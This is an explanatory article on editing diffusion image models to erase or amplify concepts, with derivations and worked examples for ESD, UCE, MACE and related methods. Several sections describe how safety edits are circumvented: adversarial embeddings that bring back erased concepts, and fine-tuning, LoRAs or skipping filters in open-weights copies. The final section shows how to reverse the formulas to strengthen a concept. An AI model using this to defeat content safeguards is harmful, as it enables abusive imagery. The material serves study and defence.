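# Editing diffusion models to remove or strengthen concepts: reliability, reversal and misuse

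## How image models use text, and where their output can be controlled

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. It is trained on a very large number of captioned images and learns whatever they contain, including what bicycles look like, Van Gogh's brushwork, the faces of film stars, and nudity. The model's publisher may not want it to reproduce all of that. Since about 2023, researchers have worked on changing trained models so that they stop producing a chosen concept, meaning anything that a prompt can name and an image can show. This is usually called concept erasure. Much the same methods can be used in reverse to make a concept appear more often or more strongly, which is called concept amplification.

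*Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes concept erasure from machine unlearning. Unlearning tries to cancel the influence of particular training examples, for instance because someone has invoked a legal right to be forgotten, and it often requires retraining. Erasure targets the meaning of a concept and leaves the training history alone. It assumes, as the survey states explicitly, that a model stores different concepts at least partly separately, so that an editor can suppress "Van Gogh" without damaging oil painting in general. What an edit can do depends largely on how far this assumption holds.

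### From noise to picture

Training begins with finished pictures and spoils them. The training program adds a little random noise to an image, then a little more, until after $T$ steps practically nothing but noise is left. One such step is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\beta_t}\,u + \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1}$$

where $u$ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with variance 1. The step shrinks the previous image $x_{t-1}$ very slightly and adds noise with variance $\beta_t$. The network receives the spoiled image and has to predict the noise in it. Generation is the same walk in reverse. The program draws a field of pure random noise, runs the network to estimate the noise, takes some of it away, and repeats, typically a few dozen times. A different starting field gives a different picture for the same prompt, which is why nobody can judge an edit from one image.

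Most published erasure experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weights model from 2022 (anyone can download its files, run them and alter them). Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, divide Stable Diffusion into three parts. An autoencoder squeezes an image into a much smaller array of numbers, the latent, and can expand a latent back into an image. A U-Net, a network whose layers first shrink their input and then enlarge it again, does the denoising on latents, which is far cheaper than working on full pictures. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. The training objective for the denoiser is

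$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert n - \Phi_\theta(z_t, c)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

where $n$ is the noise that the program added, $z_t$ the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ the text embedding and $\Phi_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$. Nothing in the formula refers to any particular concept. What the model has learned about bicycles consists in how its noise predictions shift when $c$ comes from a prompt with "bicycle" in it, and that shift is what an erasure has to alter.

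### How the words get in

Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a vector for each, and these vectors together form the text embedding. Each vector also depends on the words before its token, so "crane" has a different vector in "a building site with a crane" than in "a reed bed with a crane". A concept therefore has no single fixed vector, and several phrasings, including some that never name the concept, can produce embeddings similar enough to make the model draw it.

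Text meets image in the cross-attention layers of the U-Net. Write $f$ for the image features at one of these layers, with one vector for each location in the picture. Three learned matrices produce queries $Q = fW_Q$ from the image, and keys $K = cW_K$ and values $V = cW_V$ from the text. The layer then computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For the prompt "a red kite above a harbour", the product $QK^T$ scores every location in the half-formed picture against every token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing too large, and the softmax turns each location's scores into weights that add up to one. A patch near the top might put 0.6 of its weight on "kite" and 0.05 on "harbour" (invented numbers), and the layer then passes that patch the tokens' values mixed in those proportions. The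 layer repeats this at every denoising step.

$W_K$ and $W_V$ are attractive to edit because they act only on the text. Changing how they transform "kite" changes what every location in every picture receives for that word, and the rest of the network can stay the same. Other methods change the text encoder or more of the U-Net.

A model trained this way tends to follow its prompt rather loosely, so at generation time most systems push it. The technique, which Kim and Qi credit to Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans, is classifier-free guidance. At each step the program runs the network twice, once with the prompt's embedding $c$ and once with that of an empty prompt, $\varnothing$, and combines the two predictions:

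$$\tilde\Phi_\theta(z_t,c) = \Phi_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + \alpha\left(\Phi_\theta(z_t,c) - \Phi_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\right)$$

The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes to the prediction. When $\alpha = 1$, the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and larger values push the result further in the same direction. If one number in the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a guidance scale ($\alpha$) of 4 gives 0.2 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.4. Reversing the sign of the bracketed term steers the picture away from whatever the text describes. Some erasure methods use this reversed push as a training target, and others apply it each time the model runs, without changing any weights.

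### What has changed since Stable Diffusion 1.4

Current open models keep the general scheme but replace most of the parts. The FLUX family comes from Black Forest Labs, a German company whose team had earlier worked on Stable Diffusion. The company's *FLUX 3* (2026) presents the newest generation as multimodal flow models. In flow matching, training mixes an image $x_0$ and noise $n$ along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,n$. The network learns the direction of that line, $n - x_0$, whereas the older network learned only the noise. Sampling follows the line back from noise to image.

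For someone making an edit, the change in architecture probably matters more than the change in objective. According to NVIDIA's guide to running the model (2026), FLUX 3 Image Klein uses a transformer where Stable Diffusion has a U-Net, and replaces CLIP with Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a language model that also handles images. It processes text and image as separate streams, then combines them through joint attention, which lets each stream draw on the other. No layer has fixed text supplying all the keys and values and the image supplying only queries, so an edit written for $W_K$ and $W_V$ in Stable Diffusion has no exact counterpart. The Krea 2 models, also open-weights and from 2026, pair a diffusion transformer with a Qwen3-VL encoder too. Kim and Qi warn that methods built for one denoiser need redesign for another, and that an edited CLIP encoder carries over only to models that still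 use CLIP. FLUX 3 Image Klein and the Krea 2 models do not use it. Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 can therefore support the idea behind an edit, but they are a weaker guide to how that idea will work in a FLUX model.

FLUX 3 Image Klein accepts up to ten reference images along with the prompt, so a user can supply a concept as a picture instead of using the words an editor has redirected.

### Where output can be controlled

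Somebody who wants to keep a concept out of the pictures can step in at five points.

| Control point | Who can apply it | Who can remove it on a hosted service | Who can remove it on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, before training | The developer, by further training | Anyone who fine-tunes on the missing images |
| Weights | The developer; after an open release, anyone with a copy | The company running the service | Anyone who fine-tunes the model or has an unedited copy |
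| Sampling process | Whoever runs the model | The company | The user |
| Prompt filter | Whoever runs the model | The company | The user |
| Image filter | Whoever runs the model | The company | The user |

Developers disagree about the first row. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), Black Forest Labs' account of its safety work on the FLUX.2 models, describes filtering out several categories of nude and pornographic material, along with known sexual abuse images of children. The company does this partly because a model can combine lawful features into an unlawful picture. Lee (2026), in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, argues for keeping a broader range of images. The report gives five grounds for dropping an image, including duplication, a subject that captioning models keep getting wrong, and an origin in another AI system. None of the five is based on a kind of content such as nudity. Lee argues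 that an undesirable image with an accurate caption can be useful, because it gives the model a precise representation that a later user can steer away from. This is sensible engineering, and guidance does work this way, but it depends on somebody choosing to steer, and the person running a downloaded model may choose not to.

Most of what follows concerns the next kind of control, changes to the model's weights. Black Forest Labs makes such changes commercially: after the main training, it runs several rounds of fine-tuning that it says suppress certain concepts. Controls on the sampling process leave the weights unchanged and adjust each run, for example by adding a guidance term that steers the image away from an unwanted concept. The two filters are separate programs that check the request before generation starts and the picture once it is finished.

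On a hosted service, the customer sends a prompt through a web page or a programming interface (API), and the company runs the model on its own computers. The company can use all five controls at once and decides which ones customers can adjust. For example, according to a page that NVIDIA hosts for FLUX.1 Kontext, an older model, developers using the FLUX API cannot adjust or remove the filters for child abuse images and intimate images made without consent, but they can adjust others, such as the one for gore.

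When a model has open weights, only the safeguards built into those weights are sure to stay with each downloaded copy. The publisher can put a filter in the same repository and require its use by licence, but users can still run the model without it. Xie and colleagues give the weakness of filters as a main reason for working on erasure. The publisher also cannot correct a mistake in copies that people have already downloaded. Black Forest Labs concedes that nobody can fully withdraw those copies when someone finds a vulnerability after release.

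### An example: FLUX 3 Image Klein

The same model can be available in both settings. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), published on 15 October, announced a generator of 5.6 billion parameters, available both as a download and through the company's API, at prices from $0.009 per image. The download comes as a base model meant for fine-tuning and as a distilled version that needs fewer steps. A compressed build runs on consumer graphics cards with as little as 8 GB of memory. From the first day, common tools supported training LoRAs on the model, which are small add-on files of weight changes that are cheap to train and easy to share, so hobbyists with a gaming PC can fine-tune it. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), from 3 December, announced a successor that the company offers through its API and whose weights it licenses to companies. Licensing falls somewhere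 between the two settings, because the customer runs the model but under a contract.

Black Forest Labs filters Klein's training data, applies targeted safety training, and commissioned an outside firm, Cinder, to evaluate both versions, according to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation with FLUX* (2026). The article summarizes the company's own statements and gives no figures.

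The previous generation is better documented. The model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* lists data filtering, several rounds of fine-tuning to suppress concepts, and outside tests before release with text prompts and uploaded images. The repository includes filters for sexual and protected content. The non-commercial licence for the larger 9-billion-parameter models requires users to run those filters or review outputs by hand. The company only encourages this for the 4-billion-parameter models, which carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Neither download contains anything that would stop a user from skipping the filters.

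Cinder tested the suppression by running close to 4,000 prompts on the five FLUX.2 models and on competing open models, with human labellers judging the pictures. Black Forest Labs, which commissioned the test, reports that its fine-tuning cut vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent against earlier checkpoints, and that its models showed less than a tenth as many as other popular open-weights models. These relative figures don't give the share of attempts that still succeed, but outside testing of several checkpoints, before and after the safety training, is useful evidence that the training had an effect. The larger gap, which the company acknowledges, is that the evaluation could not directly measure robustness to fine-tuning or LoRAs, the kind of change that an open-weights release makes possible. The company expects its safeguards to raise the expertise, data and computing power that a malicious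 user would need, which may be right but is not a measured result.

### What the publisher wants and what the auditor checks

Suppose an illustrator asks the publisher of an open-weights model to remove her style. The publisher wants the model to stop producing that style when prompted for it, without changing how it renders watercolours, children's books and other illustrators' styles. The publisher also wants the edit to last after people download the model. These aims conflict, because a broader edit is more likely to block every way of producing the style but also more likely to weaken similar styles.

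Kim and Qi write the goal of erasure as $SD(y_{\text{erase}}) \notin \{x_{\text{erase}}\}$, meaning that when a prompt includes the concept, the model's output is not among the images typical of it. This is a fair statement of the first aim, but a narrow one, because it covers only prompts that include the concept. An auditor also has to check indirect descriptions, reference images, other concepts and the next round of training.

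How much an auditor can find out depends on their access to the model. Through an API, it is hard to tell whether the weights, a sampling adjustment or a filter blocked or altered a picture. The service may also change the prompt before it reaches the model. For example, the hosted version of FLUX 3 Image Klein can rewrite short prompts into longer ones. It also uses the distilled model, so a clean result there is weak evidence about the base model that anyone can download. An auditor who has the files can switch the filters off, run the original and the edited model from the same starting noise, and compare the pictures one by one. The auditor can also fine-tune the edited copy on harmless images and run the comparison again.

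## Removing a concept from the model's weights

Most current erasure methods build on two procedures from 2023. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) trains the model to steer away from a concept. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) uses a closed-form edit, which calculates new weights from an equation without training. Later methods mostly change the training objective, what the calculation must preserve, or which part of the network they edit.

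### ESD: training the model to steer away

Reversing the sign of the guidance term steers a single picture away from a concept. ESD makes that push permanent. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, start from the idea that the edited model should produce an image $x$ less often the more strongly the original model links it to the concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

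Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the new ones and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule turns $P(c \mid x)$ into $P(x \mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. Taking logarithms and then gradients with respect to the image gives

$$\nabla \log P_\theta(x) = \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\left(\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)\right)$$

The network's noise prediction is, up to a scaling factor, an estimate of such a gradient. Substituting predictions for gradients yields the training objective:

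$$L_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \Phi_\theta(z_t,c) - \left(\Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing) - \eta\left[\Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t,c) - \Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)\right]\right)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

If one number in the original prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, the new target for the prompt is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 when $\eta = 1$ and 0.2 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.7 when $\eta = 3$.

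The procedure needs the concept's name but no pictures. At each step, the model being edited partly denoises some random noise, using a prompt such as "Van Gogh". A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the remaining noise twice, once with that prompt and once with an empty one. The program combines the two predictions into a target and adjusts the trainable weights slightly to bring the edited model's own prediction closer to it. Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times.

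They also found that the result depends a good deal on which weights are trained. In pictures of cars, the cross-attention layers contributed car features only when the prompt contained the word "car", while the self-attention layers, through which parts of the image influence one another, contributed them either way. ESD-x therefore trains only the cross-attention layers and suits concepts that people request by name, such as an artist's style. ESD-u trains the rest of the U-Net and suits concepts that can appear unrequested, such as nudity. When the researchers used ESD-u to remove Van Gogh's style, it also removed traces of that style from pictures in other artists' styles.

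Thirteen people rated, from 1 to 5, how likely a picture was to be by the same artist as five real works. Imitations from the unedited model averaged 3.21, and those from ESD-x models averaged 1.12. On 4,703 prompts that often lead to inappropriate images, though many of the prompts never mention nudity, ESD-u cut the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Objects were harder to erase. After "church" was erased, an image classifier still recognised a church in 54 percent of the pictures, down from 74 percent, because the edit had often removed the crosses but left the building.

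ESD's objective steers the model away from a concept without specifying what it should generate instead. *All but One* (2023) criticises it for replacing the erased concept with completely unrelated content. For example, a prompt for an erased film star may produce an image with no person in it.

### UCE: calculating the new weights

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit only the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. The editor draws up a set $E$ of embeddings to erase and a preserve set $P$ of embeddings to leave alone. Each erased embedding $c_i$ also gets an anchor concept, which is the harmless concept, or empty prompt, that will take its place. If the anchor's embedding is $c_i^*$, the desired new output is $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}}c_i^*$. The best new matrix $W$ minimises

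$$\sum_{c_i \in E}\lVert Wc_i - v_i^*\rVert_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\lVert Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert_2^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem. Setting its derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{c_i \in E}(Wc_i - v_i^*)c_i^T + \sum_{c_j \in P}(Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j)c_j^T = 0$$

Write $C_E$ and $C_P$ for the matrices whose columns are the erased and the preserved embeddings, and $V^*$ for the matrix whose columns are the desired outputs. Collecting the terms with $W$ on one side and multiplying by the inverse of what stands beside it leads to the solution:

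$$W = \left(V^*C_E^T + W^{\text{old}}C_PC_P^T\right)\left(C_EC_E^T + C_PC_P^T\right)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings span the whole embedding space. UCE guarantees this by adding one preservation term along each coordinate axis. These terms also keep the new matrix close to the old one.

A made-up example with two dimensions shows what the formula does. Let the old matrix be the identity, so that every embedding comes out unchanged. The editor wants to erase "lighthouse", at (1, 0), by redirecting it to "building", at (0, 1), while preserving "windmill", at (0.6, 0.8). Leaving out the extra axis terms, the two brackets are

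$$\begin{pmatrix}0.36 & 0.48\\ 1.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying the first by the inverse of the second gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.75\\ 1 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

"Lighthouse" now produces (0, 1) and "windmill" still produces (0.6, 0.8), so the edit meets both requirements exactly. But "bell tower", an unprotected neighbour at (0.8, 0.6), moves to (0.45, 0.95). The anchor, "building", was not in the preserve set either, and it now produces (0.75, 0.25), which is mostly the old output for "lighthouse". Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and the axis terms resist such large changes, but it seems wise to preserve the anchor along with everything else.

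In the published experiments, the anchor is "art" for an artist's name and the empty prompt for sensitive content. If a name has several tokens, UCE aligns the last one. When UCE erased single object classes with no preserve set, the classifier still recognised the erased object in 2.6 percent of pictures on average, against 12.6 percent for ESD-u. UCE did less well on nudity. Its results there were similar to those of ESD-x, and it removed less than ESD-u. The same equation can strengthen a concept if $v_i^*$ is chosen differently.

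### Making the concept less likely

Another family of methods works on the model's skill at producing the concept and doesn't redirect a prompt.

Gradient ascent is the simplest of these. It runs ordinary training backwards on pictures of the unwanted concept, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \gamma\nabla_\theta L$, where $\gamma$ is the step size, so the error in the predicted noise grows. Unlike ESD's target, this error has no natural stopping point, so an editor has to stop early or mix in ordinary training on other images. The prediction can also become very wrong without the picture changing to a different subject. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, make this criticism of DUO, a related method that trains on preferences between images. They say it can produce degraded pictures that still show the erased subject.

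To make a task vector, the editor fine-tunes a copy of the model to make it better at the concept and records the change in every weight, $\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta^*$. Subtracting a multiple of that change from the original weights gives the edited model, $\theta = \theta^* - \alpha\tau$. If fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.40 to 0.46, subtracting the change once lowers it to 0.34. Only the fine-tuning takes much time, so the editor can then quickly try several values of $\alpha$. The subtraction isn't tied to any wording of the prompt, which helps when users can describe a concept in many ways. However, $\tau$ also contains whatever else the fine-tuning pictures had in common. If the concept is lighthouses and all the pictures showed them by the sea, the edit may also damage coastlines.

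### Searching for surviving routes

The 2023 ESD paper argued that nobody could circumvent its edit, even with access to the weights. Later attacks disproved this by finding inputs that brought erased concepts back. The two-dimensional example shows how such inputs can exist. After the UCE edit, "lighthouse" no longer produces its old output, (1, 0), but the embedding (−1/3, 4/3) does.

RECE, a closed-form method from 2024, finds and erases embeddings that can still produce a concept after a UCE-style edit. It calculates an embedding that comes close to reproducing the erased output, adds it to the list of things to erase, and solves for the weights again. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes RECE as repeatedly eliminating leftover embeddings.

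Each route the editor closes leaves less freedom to meet the other constraints. Suppose the editor adds (−1/3, 4/3) to the example, also redirected to (0, 1), and applies the UCE formula again. No 2 × 2 matrix can meet all three constraints exactly, so the formula gives a compromise. "Lighthouse" now maps to (0.24, 0.76), so it is no longer fully erased, and "windmill", which the edit was meant to preserve, moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.3, 1.1). A real model has far more freedom, but the same conflict can arise as the number of constraints grows.

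STEREO uses a search instead of a direct calculation. According to Chatthee and colleagues, it first looks for prompts that recover the erased concept, then updates the weights to suppress what the search found. AdvUnlearn uses adversarial training, which alternates between finding a change to the prompt that defeats the current edit and training against that change. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) classes AdvUnlearn with ESD as a guidance-based method. AdvUnlearn mainly changes the text encoder, so the edit depends on the model keeping that encoder. Both STEREO and AdvUnlearn take longer than a single erasure, because the search involves optimisation and has to run again as the weights change.

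Chatthee and colleagues report a trade-off between how deeply such methods erase a concept and how well they preserve others. They attribute this more to the erasing stage than to the search. Their own objective could replace that stage in a framework like STEREO's, since the search only supplies a list of things to erase.

### Erasing a hundred concepts: MACE

Both early methods work poorly on long lists of concepts. UCE kept general image quality close to the original up to about 100 erased artists, but at 500 the score for how well pictures match their prompts fell from 31.3 to 21.1. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is designed for long lists and combines two closed-form calculations with a little training.

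Redirecting only the target word can miss information about the concept that is stored in other words. Each token's vector depends on the words before it, so the later words in "a puppy on a lawn" also carry information about the puppy. When Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with that of the marker at the end of the prompt, the model still drew a puppy. MACE's first calculation therefore leaves the target word alone and edits the other words in the prompt. If the target is "airplane" and the anchor is "sky", those words receive the keys and values they would have had if "sky" had replaced "airplane" in the prompt.

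MACE next deals with the target word itself. The original model generates eight pictures of each concept, and a segmentation program marks where the concept appears in them. MACE then trains a separate LoRA for each concept, for 50 steps, to reduce attention to the target word in the marked areas. The training concentrates on the later part of generation, because editing the early steps would also damage related concepts. For example, a portrait of Bill Clinton starts as a vague face that could still become Bill Murray's, so editing those steps would damage portraits of other people named Bill.

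In the last calculation, MACE merges the LoRAs by solving for a single matrix. This matrix gives each target phrase roughly the output its own LoRA would have given, while leaving the outputs for a broad sample of ordinary captions unchanged. Averaging the LoRAs instead makes them interfere with each other.

A face recognition program's accuracy fell from 96.5 to 4.3 percent for 100 erased celebrities, and from 93.9 to 84.6 percent for 100 others whom the researchers wanted to keep. A version with averaged LoRAs and no focus on the later steps erased nearly all the targeted celebrities, but accuracy on the others was only 32 percent. Replacing the averaging with the better merge raised that to 62 percent, and adding the focus on later steps raised it to 85 percent. Overall performance still declined as the number of erased celebrities rose from 10 to 100, which Lu and colleagues see as a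 possible obstacle to erasing thousands.

### Holding the preserve set fixed: double projections

UCE minimises the total squared error, so it may distort a preserved concept to erase a target more fully. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, a 2026 paper by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues for the computer-vision conference CVPR, presents a method that prevents this trade-off. The paper also proves that when a preserved embedding overlaps with the target in a certain way, UCE must move that embedding by at least a fixed fraction of the distance it moves the target.

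To choose the anchor, the editor names several safe concepts, and their method projects the target's embedding onto the space those concepts span. This step is optional but usually makes the edit smaller. The other projection writes the new matrix as $W^{\text{old}} + \Delta W$ and requires $\Delta W c_j = 0$ for every preserved embedding $c_j$. Among the changes that meet this condition, it picks the one that brings the targets closest to their anchors.

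With one target, the lighthouse example gives exactly the same result as under UCE, but the results differ once the editor adds the surviving route. "Windmill" then stays at exactly (0.6, 0.8), while "lighthouse" moves only about halfway to its destination, to (0.48, 0.52). The preserve set now has priority, so a conflict leaves the erasure incomplete. If the preserve set filled the entire embedding space, no change would be possible, so for long lists Zhang and colleagues protect only the strongest directions.

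On ten object classes in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the classifier recognised the erased object in 0.8 percent of pictures, compared with 7.8 percent for UCE and 7.2 percent for ESD. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 2.4 points, compared with 6.7 for UCE and 19.5 for ESD. The mathematical guarantee of no loss covers only the listed embeddings, and in a real prompt a word's vector also depends on its position and the words around it.

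### Finding the features first: ConceptACP

The methods described so far choose layers by their function and then change everything in them. ConceptACP, which Xiahou and colleagues published in October 2026, first tries to find the concept inside the network. It uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person could name.

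ConceptACP compares feature activity on 50 prompts that contain the concept with activity on prompts that don't. It selects the cross-attention block with the most distinctive feature, then multiplies the relevant features in that block by a negative number. Earlier methods left the component that alters the features attached to the model, so anyone with the files could remove it. ConceptACP instead records the block's output with the altered features and trains the block to produce that output by itself. This training uses stored inputs and outputs of that one block, so it doesn't require running the rest of the model.

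The main tests used SDXL-Turbo, a newer Stable Diffusion model that makes a picture in one to four steps. In one-step generation, ConceptACP suppressed the concept in 80 percent of pictures, averaged over nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. The best competitor reached 44 percent. ESD reached 17 percent, no better than the unedited model, perhaps because it is designed to work across many denoising steps and here there is only one. Parachutes still appeared in more than half of the pictures even with ConceptACP. Their appearance is spread over nine features, compared with two for nudity.

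ConceptACP has no anchor either, and when erasing nudity it sometimes removed the whole person. It also needs a suitable sparse autoencoder. Xiahou and colleagues could use public ones, but someone editing a less studied model might have to train one first.

### Flow-matching transformers

Two papers treat ESD as unusable on flow-matching models such as the FLUX models and Stable Diffusion 3. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls it fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3's sampling program, and Zhang and colleagues exclude it from their FLUX tests because the network predicts a direction rather than noise. This looks more like a problem with the existing code than with the idea. On a straight path between image and noise, the direction equals $(n - x_t)/(1-t)$, so it is a shifted and rescaled noise prediction. ESD's target combines two predictions with weights $1+\eta$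 and $-\eta$. Because these weights add up to one, the target is equivalent in either form.

The missing cross-attention layers are a bigger obstacle. Zhang and colleagues avoid it by applying the closed-form edits to the embedding layers, before text and image are combined. On an earlier FLUX model, double projections reduced recognition of the erased object from 90.6 to 1.0 percent. UCE reduced it only to 23.9 percent, and most golf balls and gas pumps were still recognized. Accuracy on other classes fell by 0.6 points with double projections and 2.2 points with UCE.

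EraseAnything (2025), designed for FLUX-type transformers, trains a LoRA that reduces attention to the target's words, with an added training term to protect other concepts. Each concept gets its own LoRA, and *Mosaic* (2026) averages them when it tests EraseAnything on several concepts at once. *Mosaic* also adapts MACE by applying MACE's merging calculation to the linear layers of a transformer. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure in flow-matching models as reward optimisation, so training depends on a score for the result.

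### What the edits cost

Zhang and colleagues timed ESD, UCE and double projections on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an Nvidia 3090, a gaming card. Xiahou and colleagues timed ConceptACP on SDXL-Turbo with an A800, a data-centre card, so ConceptACP's time isn't directly comparable with the other three.

| Method | Weights it changes | Cost for one concept |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | Cross-attention layers, or the rest of the U-Net | 11.2 minutes |
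| UCE | Keys and values in cross-attention | 7.2 seconds |
| Double projections | The same; embedding layers in FLUX | 7.4 seconds |
| MACE | Keys and values in cross-attention | 8 generated pictures and 50 training steps, plus the two calculations |
| ConceptACP | One cross-attention block | 11.2 minutes, or under 3 with lower-precision arithmetic |

All of these methods take far less compute than training a model. The speed of the closed-form methods matters mainly because it lets an editor try dozens of settings in an afternoon. Testing the results will usually take longer than making the edit.

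### The editor's choices

Whatever method the publisher uses to remove the illustrator's style, somebody has to choose the wording of the target, the anchor, the preserve set, the layers and the strength.

Her name is the obvious phrase to erase, but users may also misspell it or name her best-known book. Lu and colleagues found that after UCE had erased "airplane", a classifier still detected one in 40 percent of pictures generated for that word and in 50 percent for "aircraft", "plane" and "jet". This is a reason to erase several phrasings, or to use a method that trains on varied prompts. But each added phrase requires another change to the same weights, and erasing a common surname will also affect other people who have it.

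Using "illustration" as the anchor would leave users with a plausible picture. The empty prompt is easier to justify when no replacement is obviously right, but it gives less control over what appears. Chatthee and colleagues argue that distant anchors require larger weight changes and so do more damage, which favours a close anchor, but if it is too close, the style may remain recognisable. *All but One* adds that redirecting to a broader anchor can also affect nearby concepts. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces AGE, which automatically selects the anchor for each erased concept. AGE took 91 minutes when Zhang and colleagues timed it.

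The preserve set should include the anchor and the illustrators whose work most resembles hers. Zhang and colleagues point to evidence from AGE that erasure mainly affects a small neighbourhood of related concepts, which supports using a short, well-chosen list. The UCE experiments support using a long one. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists, they had to preserve about 500 others to keep artists on neither list almost unchanged. Adding names to UCE's preserve set takes little effort, so a long list is probably the safer default with that method. With double projections, a long list leaves less room for the erasure. In either case, the editor should keep some similar illustrators off the list to check later how the edit affected unprotected artists.

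The case for editing only the cross-attention layers is strong for a named style but contested for nudity. Gandikota and colleagues recommend editing the other layers for nudity, because it can appear when the prompt doesn't mention it. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) suggests that ESD's negative guidance, not the choice of layers, caused the weaker results. Figures for MACE, which edits only cross-attention, support this objection: a detector found 111 exposed body parts in its images, against 123 for ESD-u and 315 for ESD-x. Within cross-attention, Lu and colleagues got the best balance between erasing some celebrities and preserving others by training keys and values together. Training only the values for the same number of steps erased more but badly damaged images of the other celebrities.

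Strength is the easiest setting to change and to overdo. With ESD-u, raising $\eta$ from 1 to 3 increased the share of nudity removed from 83 to 88 percent, but doubled the loss of accuracy on unrelated objects from 7 to 14 percent. At 10, the edit removed 92 percent of nudity and the accuracy loss rose to 34 percent. Chatthee and colleagues replace the multiplier with a limit. In training, they push the erased concept's keys and values away from the old ones only until the similarity falls below a chosen value, and they try to retain at least 40 percent of the original similarity to the anchor's keys and values. A limit is easier to reason about than a multiplier because the push ends once the edit has gone far enough. It is sensible for the illustrator to start with a weak edit and strengthen it only as far as the tests require.

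## Strengthening or redirecting a concept with the same methods

An erasure formula moves a model away from a concept by a set amount. Reversing the direction makes the model produce the concept more readily, and changing the target can make one phrase produce the images that belong to another. Researchers have put both variants to good use, and some have also published warnings about them.

### Reversing the sign

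Changing the minus sign in ESD's training target to a plus gives

$$\Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing) + \eta\left[\Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t,c) - \Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)\right]$$

This is the formula for classifier-free guidance, with $\eta$ as the guidance scale, so training a model on it builds the guidance into the weights. With the same predictions as before, 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, $\eta = 3$ gives a target of 1.1, where the erasing version gave −0.7. Setting $\eta = 1$ gives 0.5, which the model already predicts, so $\eta$ must be above 1 to strengthen the concept. Ordinary guidance then multiplies the effect. At a guidance scale of 4, the unedited model gives 1.4 and the edited model gives 0.2 + 4 × 0.9 = 3.8, the same result as the unedited model at a scale of 12.

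For UCE, subtracting the old matrix from the solution makes the symmetry visible:

$$W - W^{\text{old}} = \left(V^* - W^{\text{old}}C_E\right)C_E^T\left(C_EC_E^T + C_PC_P^T\right)^{-1}$$

The first bracket is the requested change in the concept's output. Reversing that change flips the sign of every number in the weight edit but leaves its size the same.

In the two-dimensional example, "lighthouse" is at (1, 0) and "windmill", at (0.6, 0.8), is in the preserve set. To strengthen "lighthouse", the editor sets its target output to (2, 0), twice the old one. The formula gives

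$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2 & -0.75\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

"Windmill" stays where it was. "Bell tower", the unprotected neighbour at (0.8, 0.6), moves to (1.15, 0.6), so it produces more of what makes a lighthouse. "Building", also unprotected, moves from (0, 1) to (−0.75, 1), which makes it less like a lighthouse. If the editor had instead suppressed "lighthouse" by setting its target to (0, 0), "bell tower" would have moved equally far the other way, to (0.45, 0.6). Amplification therefore spills over to neighbours just as erasure does, and the preserve set needs the same care.

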